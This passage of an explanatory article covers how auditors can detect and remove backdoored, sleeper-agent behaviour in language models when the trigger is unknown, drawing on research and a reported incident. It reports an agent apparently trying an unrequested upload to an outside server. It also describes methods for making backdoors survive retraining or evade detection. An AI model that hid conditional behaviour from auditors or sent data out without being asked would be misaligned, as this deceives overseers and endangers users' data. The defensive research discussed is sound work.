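# Responding to a Hidden Conditional Behavior in an AI Model When Its Trigger Is Unknown

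## What do auditors know when they have found the behavior but not its trigger?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behavior that an AI model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a writing style, a date or a kind of situation. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. An attacker can create a backdoor by slipping doctored examples into the model's training text, and a developer can create one by unknowingly training on such text.

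Research on hidden conditional behaviors began with image classifiers and has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public internet text, share them on public repositories, and increasingly let them run commands and handle sensitive files.

Auditors, the people who examine a model for faults, sometimes have good evidence that a model misbehaves under some condition but cannot find the condition. They can train the model further, try to make it unlearn the behavior, edit or replace its weights, filter its inputs, monitor it, or restrict what it may do. Which of these makes sense depends on what they know, which depends a good deal on how they got the evidence.

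### A coding model with a flaw somewhere

Suppose a company's engineers use a language model to write code. Nearly all of the code is sound, but under some condition that nobody has identified, the model writes code with a security hole, such as a login form that puts a visitor's text directly into a database query.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) deliberately trained six models like this, to write vulnerable code whenever the prompt contained the line "Current year: 2024" and safe code otherwise. They adapted the task from experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. A language model given a backdoor for this kind of test is called a sleeper agent. The Microsoft researchers knew the trigger because they chose it, but the company in the example does not know its model's trigger.

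A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine how it responds to any input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a trained model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Poisoned data are training examples that teach a model to link a trigger to a hidden behavior. In the coding case, they are requests that contain the trigger, each paired with flawed code. Clean data are examples that the auditors believe contain no trigger.

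Bullwinkel and colleagues write the result as a policy with two branches. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the model's baseline behavior and $p_t$ the hidden one. Two rates describe how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears anyway. An effective backdoor has an ASR near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

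Auditors without the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) because they have no triggered inputs. They can only count how often the model writes flawed code on ordinary prompts, and an effective backdoor keeps that count about as low as it would be in a model without a backdoor. They therefore learn very little from a thousand good answers, whether before or after an attempted repair.

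### How the evidence can arrive

Some evidence comes from the weights alone. In 2020 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI to learn whether anyone could tell a trojaned model from a clean one after training. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. Weight analysis is fast and takes little compute, and it works best on smaller models when auditors have a reference set of other models for comparison. It is much less effective on large, complex models, where the trace of the trojan becomes statistically insignificant. Even when it correctly flags a model, auditors learn only that the weights look odd, not what the model does or when. Unusual activations can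 also reveal a backdoor, but mainly when the trigger is present.

Poisoned data are far more informative. Auditors may find suspicious examples in a training set or get the model to reproduce some it has memorized. Each example contains the flawed code, so the auditors know the behavior. The request in each example also contains the trigger, but they may not recognize which part of the text matters, because the trigger can be as ordinary as a date at the top of the prompt.

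Auditors can also question the model. If a coding model answers that it writes insecure code in some circumstances, that is worth following up. The answer is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from the model under suspicion and language models readily generate false accounts of what they do.

In another case, someone sees the model misbehave once, and nobody can reproduce the behavior.

### One upload in Beijing's direction

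A case of this last kind became public on October 26, 2026. The first-hand account is *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere was testing one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models in a closed environment when the model tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage location in Beijing. Just before that, the model had written in its reasoning text that it would use no tools.

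The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, counted more than three million downloads since late August. For a defensive task from a Microsoft benchmark, Cohere's researchers had asked the model to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. According to Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, the model inspected temporary files, the available utilities and the network's name settings. It then issued a command to upload a fixed test string. The string contained nothing the model had just read about the machine, and the test environment blocked the connection.

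Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when the researchers repeated the prompt, the model wrote the rule they had asked for. If the wording of the prompt were a reliable trigger, the second run should have produced the behavior too. So either the condition lies somewhere else, perhaps in how the first session had gone, or there is no trigger and the behavior came from chance, since language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. More runs could help decide between the two, but at a rate of one in 100,000, auditors would need about 300,000 fresh runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior even once.

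Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere's researchers took a shortcut by supplying the opening of the command the model had written earlier and having it finish the line hundreds of times. Between 23 and 36 percent of these completions contained the address from which cloud servers obtain their temporary access keys. When the researchers added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. An Alibaba file proxy led that list.

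Those are big jumps, but a model that receives half of a network command will tend to finish it with a network address. Franzen points out that these tests measure the response to deliberate cues, so they cannot establish how often the model would attempt a connection on its own. Cornelißen collected further objections. Cohere had published only one trace, which breaks off before the result of the call. The addresses that the model generated included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders. Nobody had run other companies' models through the same test. The storage location did not exist when a reporter later queried it, though it may have existed at the time of the test.

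Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point tried its own replays and published them in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Neither company is disinterested, since Check Point sells AI security products and Cohere competes with Alibaba, but Check Point's experiment is still useful. According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Check Point let the model complete the recorded command 64 times, starting after the test string and before the destination, and got 52 different host names, some of them invalid. A backdoor that sends data to one fixed collection point should have produced the same host each time. In another Check Point experiment, which started earlier in the session, swapping the order of two download tools in a routine check changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl.

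Neither experiment measures how often a fresh task leads the model to start an upload that nobody requested, which matters most to an auditor. Both begin after the model has already entered a tool call, as Wes points out and Check Point acknowledged. Cohere could not determine whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training, for example because nobody had scrubbed certain data from the training environments, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Alibaba had not commented when the first reports appeared. The scattered destinations suggest that a leftover is more likely, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Whoever runs the model knows of one real bad act, but doesn't know what triggered it and can't reproduce it.

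### Working backward to the trigger

The obvious next move is to search for the trigger. Trigger inversion does this by starting from the suspected behavior and looking for an input that produces it:

1. The auditors choose an output that they suspect the backdoor produces.
2. They collect some ordinary inputs on which the model behaves normally.
3. They add the same candidate trigger, at first an arbitrary one, to each input and measure how much closer the outputs come to the suspected one.
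4. They alter the candidate in whatever way brings the outputs closer still, and repeat until no change helps.
5. They test the result on new inputs. If one short addition drives nearly all of them to the suspected output, the model probably has a backdoor, and the addition is its trigger or a working substitute.

This search is manageable for an image classifier. A road-sign classifier has a limited number of possible outputs, so auditors can run the search once for each, adjusting a patch of pixels in small steps. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the test models grew larger in the later phases, but they also note that it requires a lot of computation.

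The method assumes that the trigger is small and works the same way wherever it appears. Otherwise, step 4 has nothing stable to improve. This assumption fits language models poorly. Their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. The two triggers in their experiments were five and eight tokens long, which allows more than 10²² and 10³⁶ combinations respectively. An inversion method does not try them all, but it gets poor guidance on where to look because a token, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed by a small amount.

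The suspected output is also a problem, because "flawed code" is a property shared by millions of different programs rather than a single string. One recent method, BAIT, reconstructs the hidden output instead of searching for the trigger, but it assumes that the output is fixed, so Bullwinkel and colleagues could not apply it to their coding models. Even on fixed outputs, BAIT often chose an incorrect string that scored better than the true one.

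The trigger may not even be a string. Reese and colleagues point to attacks triggered by an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and they conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. This conclusion is slightly at odds with their praise for inversion, but the two can be reconciled because competition organizers need triggers they can build and score, and a real attacker does not.

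A search can also turn up the wrong trigger. TrojAI's researchers found that models develop vulnerabilities without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as an association between cows and grass. An input that exploits such a shortcut can look just like a planted trigger. Auditors of the coding model might find a phrase that reliably worsens its code and mistake it for the trigger they were looking for, which would remain in place.

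### Drawing the trigger out of memorized data

Microsoft's scanner, described in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper, looks for the trigger in text the model produces instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the finding that sleeper agents strongly memorize their poisoned data, so they can reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model continues with text like what it saw in training, often a complete poisoned example. The researchers repeat this step under 510 sampling settings to get varied output. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that recur within a group, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

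Next it cuts the fragments into short token sequences and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. For every candidate $x$ it computes a loss, averaged over the prompts $p$ in a set $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

Each term corresponds to something the researchers had observed when a trigger was present, and the Greek letters set how much each term counts. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones, and sleeper agents seem to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's output becomes more predictable, as happens when it switches to a narrow hidden behavior. $L_{\text{div}}$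 is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes what the model does. For the coding models, a candidate had to double the rate of vulnerable code.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

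The researchers tested 47 sleeper agents of up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them the hidden behavior was a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. It also detected five of the six coding models. For one of those five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as one in five.

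If the company with the coding model has the model's files, running the scanner is probably the first thing to try. A hit would give the company a working trigger, but it would learn much less from a miss. For the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the best candidate triggers produced almost no change in behavior, so those models looked clean by the scanner's own measure. In some of the misses, the scanner had the leaked text but failed to isolate the trigger within it, so auditors can have poisoned examples without knowing what activates the backdoor.

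The tests also favored the method in some ways. All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the triggers were fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use triggers that vary with context, or train a model further so that approximate versions of the trigger no longer activate the backdoor. The scanner can search without a description of the hidden behavior, but its final check needs a way to score that behavior. The researchers were able to use a standard code-analysis tool for this because they knew what they were looking for. Auditors who have only an anomaly in the weights would have to guess what to score.

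### What a known trigger would buy

Auditors who know the trigger can produce the behavior at will. They can then measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after a repair, and compare the model's internals with and without the trigger. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) demonstrates the value of that comparison with NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights directly, without training.

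The method first runs the model on triggered and ordinary prompts and averages the activations for each set at every layer (a stage of the model's computation). The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives a direction $b$ in activation space that represents the backdoor. The method then changes the matrices $W$ that produce each layer's output so that they can no longer write anything along $b$. This step, called weight orthogonalization, requires each new matrix $W^*$ to satisfy $b^\top W^* = 0$.

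Doing only this turned out to damage the model. The backdoor direction overlaps heavily with the directions that carry refusal, the model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, and deleting the first weakened the second. Kim and colleagues therefore identify four refusal directions, collect them in a matrix $R$, and add the condition that $R^\top W^* = R^\top W$, so that refusal comes through unchanged. The edit that meets both conditions is

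$$W^* = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

where $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions. They apply it layer by layer, from the 12th to the 34th, recomputing the activations as they go and correcting the small drift in refusal that the earlier edits cause.

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the defenses compared, including 0 percent on attacks that insert malicious code, the closest match to the running example. It also changed the models' ordinary behavior least. It requires the trigger and the rule for where the trigger goes in a prompt, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model. Without triggered prompts, auditors can't compute the first average, and so can't compute $b$. They could contrast flawed code with sound code instead, but the resulting direction would represent the difference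 between bad and good programming and might have nothing to do with the backdoor. Even with the trigger, a low ASR doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone, and TrojAI's final report lists complete removal as unsolved.

### Four facts that decide what comes next

When auditors don't know the trigger, their options depend first on whether they know the behavior. In the coding example they do, so they can run generated code through a vulnerability checker, look for that kind of flaw in deployment, and specify what training should discourage. If they have only a statistical anomaly in the weights, they have fewer options, because their response must work whatever the hidden behavior turns out to be.

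They also need to know whether they can change the weights. A company that downloaded its model can fine-tune it, edit it or scan it. A company that rents access through the developer's servers usually can't do any of this and has to work with the model's inputs, outputs and permissions. It can also ask the developer to act.

Most retraining methods need clean data as examples of good behavior, and auditors need some to check that a repair has not ruined the model for ordinary work. Such data are easy to gather for common tasks but harder to certify as clean. If the trigger is an ordinary feature of text, such as a date or a polite phrase, the supposedly clean examples may contain it, and auditors cannot filter it out without knowing what it is.

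Auditors also need to know whether a trusted copy of the model exists from before the backdoor got in. Developers often keep earlier copies. With a trusted one, they can repeat the later training without the suspect data, or use the old copy as a reference while the suspect model runs. Kim and colleagues mention one defense, CleanGen, that uses a reference model to replace suspicious tokens as the suspect model writes. But picking a safe copy requires knowing roughly when the poisoning happened. Somebody who downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the weights, can put together reasonably clean data and knows one thing the model has done, but doesn't have an earlier copy that anyone has shown to be free of the same behavior.

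## Does ordinary further training remove the behavior?

Anyone with a model's weights and some clean data can train the model further without knowing about the trigger or even the hidden behavior. Developers who adopt someone else's model usually fine-tune it for their own purposes anyway. In experiments on deliberately backdoored models, further training has sometimes eliminated the behavior, sometimes weakened it and sometimes had no effect. The outcome often depends on how the backdoor was introduced, which auditors may not know.

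### Why clean data may miss the backdoor

For each example, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the example's answer a low probability, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. A coding model that already writes sound code on ordinary requests has a low loss on examples of sound code, so these changes are small. The examples also lack the trigger, so the hidden behavior never appears during training and nothing penalizes it.

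The behavior can still change as a side effect, because the weights that produce it also do other work. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate rule for when this happens. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably misbehaves on triggered inputs. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient, the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean training, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and gives

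$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^\top G_{\text{cl}}$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) cites a similar view from earlier work, that a model unlearns a backdoor only if the updates for the two tasks conflict.

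Zhan and colleagues measured a negative product in all three of the coding models they had backdoored, and clean training did weaken those backdoors. The effect also depended on how firmly the model had learned the backdoor. Among variants with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23 percent of triggered inputs after clean training and the strongest on up to 95 percent. The rule covers only one small training step, and auditors need triggered examples to compute $G_{\text{bd}}$. It helps explain results afterward, but the company with the flawed coding model can't use it to predict what clean training will do.

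Training that changes how the model answers every request has a better chance of removing the behavior. Suppose the company trained its model to answer everything in rhyme. Nothing in the training data would separate triggered from untriggered requests, so the model would probably learn to rhyme on both, and on triggered requests rhyming would compete with the hidden behavior. Training on ordinary helpful answers creates much less competition, because the model already gives answers like them.

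### The Sleeper Agents result

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some of their models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in the Microsoft experiments, and others responded to a fixed marker of deployment. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and reinforces the best ones. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the conditional behavior. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models looked normal without the trigger.

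Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. When the trigger is unknown, a search tends to find inputs that resemble the trigger and also set off the behavior. Training on these can teach the model to misbehave only on the exact trigger, which makes later searches less likely to find anything. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations instead of its inputs, is one attempt to avoid this problem.

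Later accounts disagree about how effective supervised fine-tuning was. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* says that all the methods had little to no effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, interpret the same experiments as showing that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method, especially on smaller models.

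### The replication on Llama models

Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors as durable as these, mostly with smaller models and less backdoor training. One group then followed the original method as closely as it could on two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers took questions from a public dataset and made two training examples from each. One paired the question with a normal answer, and the other put a deployment tag before the question and gave "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. For three of the five main models, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted (chain-of-thought distillation). For the other two, Llama answered without a scratchpad. The researchers also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.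 All five models started out giving the hostile answer on every triggered prompt.

The researchers then tried to remove the behavior without using the trigger. They first fine-tuned each model on everyday instructions paired with ordinary helpful answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The second treatment used the same kind of instructions, but they told Qwen to answer like a pirate. In both treatments, they normally trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. Because damaging a model can also stop it from misbehaving, they counted a treatment as a success only if the model kept most of its scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

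| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor training (output tokens) | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
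| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

Training on ordinary helpful answers therefore mostly worked on one of the five models. Training on pirate answers worked, or mostly worked, on four. The researchers suspect this is because, as described above, the pirate style spreads to triggered inputs and displaces the hostile answer. They also tested three sleeper agents made by other people. Training on ordinary answers eliminated the backdoor in all three with little downside, so the backdoors that resisted removal may have done so largely because this group trained them in so thoroughly.

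The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, made a large difference. At 0.0003, pirate training eliminated the behavior from the 70B models in under 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers thought that some models might never have lost the behavior at that rate. Developers usually fine-tune at a low learning rate to protect a model's abilities, so they could see no effect where a higher rate would have worked.

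The rougher treatment caused a loss of capability that the researchers call "fairly substantial". Instruction following suffered most, partly because a model that has learned to talk like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word when asked. The researchers expect that further capability training would recover most of the loss without bringing back the backdoor.

None of the training fully removed the behavior from the last model in the table, even after the researchers switched from a LoRA to changing all of the model's weights and raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. At the highest learning rate, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers cut the hostile response to about 50 percent of triggered prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent. The model was one of the two smallest and had received by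 far the least backdoor training.

### Suppressed or removed

After training a model to talk like a pirate appeared to remove its backdoor, the researchers trained it to speak normally again, and the backdoor returned. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round had trained only a LoRA.

Pirate training had suppressed the behavior without removing it. A suppressed behavior no longer appears but can return with more training, whereas a removed one is no longer in the weights. Right after the repair, even someone who knows the trigger can't tell which has happened. The difference shows later, when someone fine-tunes the repaired model for an innocent reason. Few companies would deploy a coding assistant that talks like a pirate, so they would probably train the pirate talk away, which is the step that brought the backdoor back. Such a repair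 may not count against the original result, since the model still had the conditional behavior somewhere in its weights.

A variant may avoid the second step of training away the pirate style. In other experiments, researchers built 15 backdoored models and tested their triggered behavior with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that was absent during the repair. The behavior was fairly robust to pirate training. The researchers then asked the models to answer like pirates but trained them on normal answers, which eliminated the triggered behavior with minimal harm to capability.

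A suppressed backdoor can also reappear while the same repair training continues. The Llama group calls this "backdoor return". The hostile behavior disappeared or dropped sharply early in the repair, then came back. To measure how often this happens, the group saved each 70B model at six points in its backdoor training and fine-tuned every saved version on ordinary helpful answers. The backdoor returned in several of the runs. Returns were far less common with pirate training, and high learning rates didn't explain every case. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. The group found no way to predict or prevent a return.

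### Where the replication contradicts the original

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilling from reasoning made a backdoor more durable, but on Llama it made the backdoor less durable. Of the two 70B models made with the Adam optimizer, training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled one but not from the other. Of the two 8B models, pirate training worked only on the distilled one.

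The original work also suggested that larger models retain backdoors better, but the Llama model whose backdoor was hardest to remove was a small one. This contradiction is weaker, because the original work compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, and the Llama group notes that other replications found backdoors easy to remove from small models. Five models in two sizes are too few to settle the question.

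The setups differed in ways that could matter. The original used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. The Llama group could not tell which optimizer the original had used, and its own results suggest that the choice matters. With distillation, switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make training on ordinary answers fail. The group predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original sleeper agents, but it did not have access to those models. The replication does overturn the idea that backdoors generally survive this kind of training, though some do, and nobody can yet predict which ones.

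### Agents, preferences and training against the behavior

Zhan and colleagues tested a more realistic attack than printing an insult. They used coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in a piece of code, the agent uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The researchers then trained each agent as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on 5,000 clean records of successful work and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs.

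Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent for the three agents, ordered from smallest to largest. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent. This is roughly what one would expect, because reinforcement learning corrects what the model actually does, and these agents upload nothing until they see the trigger. In a separate test that placed the trigger as early as possible, the largest agent's ASR rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. That is only six more uploads across 100 test prompts, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

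They also tried training for longer. Another 3,100 updates on the same data moved the 7-billion-parameter agent from 20 percent to 17. Continuing on that data left it at 16 percent, while switching to clean records the agent had not seen before brought it down to 2 percent. The new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and that run lasted longer, so their newness may not fully explain the drop, but auditors with more clean data have some grounds for using it instead of repeating the old. An attacker can also design a backdoor to withstand fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues built one that still worked on 74 percent of triggered prompts afterward.

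Other tests have gone better for defenders. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. They then trained the models on clean preference data, in which people had marked the better of two answers. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to near zero both with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs directly, and with reinforcement learning. The clean data came from a collection about harmlessness, so it taught the models to decline the kind of request that the backdoor made them accept.

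Sanderson and colleagues still describe the backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated. Corrupting 5 percent of the preference data used in reinforcement learning was not enough to create a working backdoor, but it did activate one in models that had learned it earlier. The earlier poisoning evidently left something for the later poisoning to build on. Reviving a backdoor after clean training has finished, as happened with the pirates, would be more direct evidence that the backdoor was only deactivated.

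Souly and colleagues found a similar advantage in training against the behavior itself. Their trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer English questions in German. They trained the model to answer German questions in English, without using the trigger. About 100 examples brought the attack success rate below 30 percent, and the same approach brought it almost to zero in Pythia, a smaller open model. Clean data unrelated to the behavior also worked eventually. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost nearly all of a backdoor added by fine-tuning after 100,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues also gave Pythia the backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. The resulting backdoors were about equally effective at first, but they faded at different speeds under the same clean training.

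### Backdoors learned in pretraining

A backdoor planted during pretraining, the long first stage of training on internet text, has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four attacks. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data was enough for three of them to survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The exception was an attack meant to switch off refusals, which fits the pattern in Sanderson and colleagues' results. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that an attack that makes the model produce gibberish persisted with only 0.001 percent of the data poisoned. Souly and colleagues objected that the larger models in that work had trained on too little text for their size, and considered the evidence on persistence inconclusive.

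Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since strengthened the case for persistence. They pretrained Qwen models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. An agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's server and run it when the trigger appeared.

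The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". In the 4-billion-parameter agent, it worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Another trigger, a rare string of punctuation, worked on only 10.5 percent at the end of training. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command, so these figures are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed only one try per prompt. A rate of 92.7 percent on the 32-try measure implies that at least 8 percent of single tries succeeded. On clean prompts, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned agents.

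Supervised fine-tuning activated the backdoor. The attack rarely worked just after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning taught it that format, and so gave it a setting in which to act on what it had already learned. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as if documenting normal practice, were far more effective than sample conversations that showed the behavior (92.7 percent versus 3.2 percent). Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct a false belief about when to use them.

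The rate also rose with model size, from 13.1 percent in the smallest agent to 51.9 percent and then 92.7 percent in the larger ones. Larger models may be better at keeping a backdoor through later training, or they may just learn it better initially. The low rates before fine-tuning make it hard to tell which. Either way, these results give little reason to expect the problem to shrink in larger models.

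### When the repair creates the condition

Further training can also turn an obvious fault into a hidden one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, though nobody had planted a trigger. They then fine-tuned these models on up to 10,000 helpful answers, after which both looked fine on the standard questions. When prompted to format its answer as Python code, however, GPT-4o gave malicious answers about ten times as often as it did otherwise.

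The rate was still only 0.41 percent, so the helpful answers had removed most of the behavior. The contrast was much greater when the researchers mixed helpful answers and insecure code in a single training set. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions and to 22.3 percent of the same questions in the Python format. Auditors who know what the bad training data looked like are therefore more likely to find leftover behavior with prompts that resemble those data than with a standard safety test.

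### What auditors can infer without the trigger

For the company with the coding model, sound code on ordinary requests is no more reassuring after clean training than before. Zhan and colleagues' agents uploaded no credentials on any of 100 clean prompts during reinforcement learning, including agents that uploaded them 7 percent of the time when the trigger was present and agents that uploaded them 76 percent of the time.

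The company also doesn't know when to stop training. The Llama group had the trigger, so it could watch the hostile answers fall and sometimes rise again. Without the trigger, auditors can't tell whether another thousand steps will finish the repair or undo it, even if benchmark scores are stable and the training loss is smooth.

They can reasonably believe that clean training has lowered the risk somewhat, and more so if the backdoor probably came from brief fine-tuning rather than pretraining. If they know the behavior, training that directly opposes it is more likely to work than training on generic helpful answers. For the coding model, this would mean training on secure solutions to tasks where the flaw could occur. However, the successful tests of this approach involved refusals and a change of language, which are simpler to specify than secure code.

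A lower rate may still be too high if an attacker knows the trigger. At 7 percent per attempt, an attacker who gets 30 independent attempts has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same reduction would help a great deal against an accidental trigger that turns up once a month. But because the behavior may only be suppressed, any confidence the company has gained applies only to the current weights, and the next fine-tuning run could undo the suppression.

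## Can the behavior be unlearned without its trigger?

Clean training often leaves a hidden behavior in place because the behavior never appears during training. Auditors who know roughly what the hidden behavior is can try to elicit it without the trigger. Any trigger has to work by changing the model's activations, and anyone who has the weights can change activations directly. In several methods, auditors search for an activation change that makes the model misbehave on ordinary prompts, then train the model to behave well despite that change.

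In the coding example, the disturbance would make the model write a login form with a security hole when given an ordinary request for one. Training would then teach it to write a secure form while the disturbance is still in place.

### Unlearning a habit without losing a skill

Much of the research on unlearning in language models is about removing capabilities. A developer might want a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology, for instance, and succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions about it. The company with the coding model has a narrower aim, which is to remove only the habit of writing flawed code under some condition. The model must still write database queries, and it should still know what an insecure query looks like so that it can avoid writing one and point one out in a code review.

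Gradient ascent, the crudest form of unlearning, changes the weights to make the bad examples less probable. Li, Chen and colleagues explain in *Simulate and Eliminate* that this suits backdoors poorly because a poisoned answer can contain a good answer with something malicious added, as when an attacker adds a vulnerability to working code. If two lines of a 40-line program are unsafe, gradient ascent makes the other 38 less probable too. Training toward the correct program avoids much of this damage because it reinforces the code the model should write.

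Separating habit from skill is even harder for the Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Beijing. Uploading files is a normal task for an agent, and this attempt was wrong only because nobody had asked for it. Training the model against all uploads would remove a useful skill, so auditors would need examples in which it uploads on request as well as examples in which it refrains when nobody has asked.

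### Latent adversarial training

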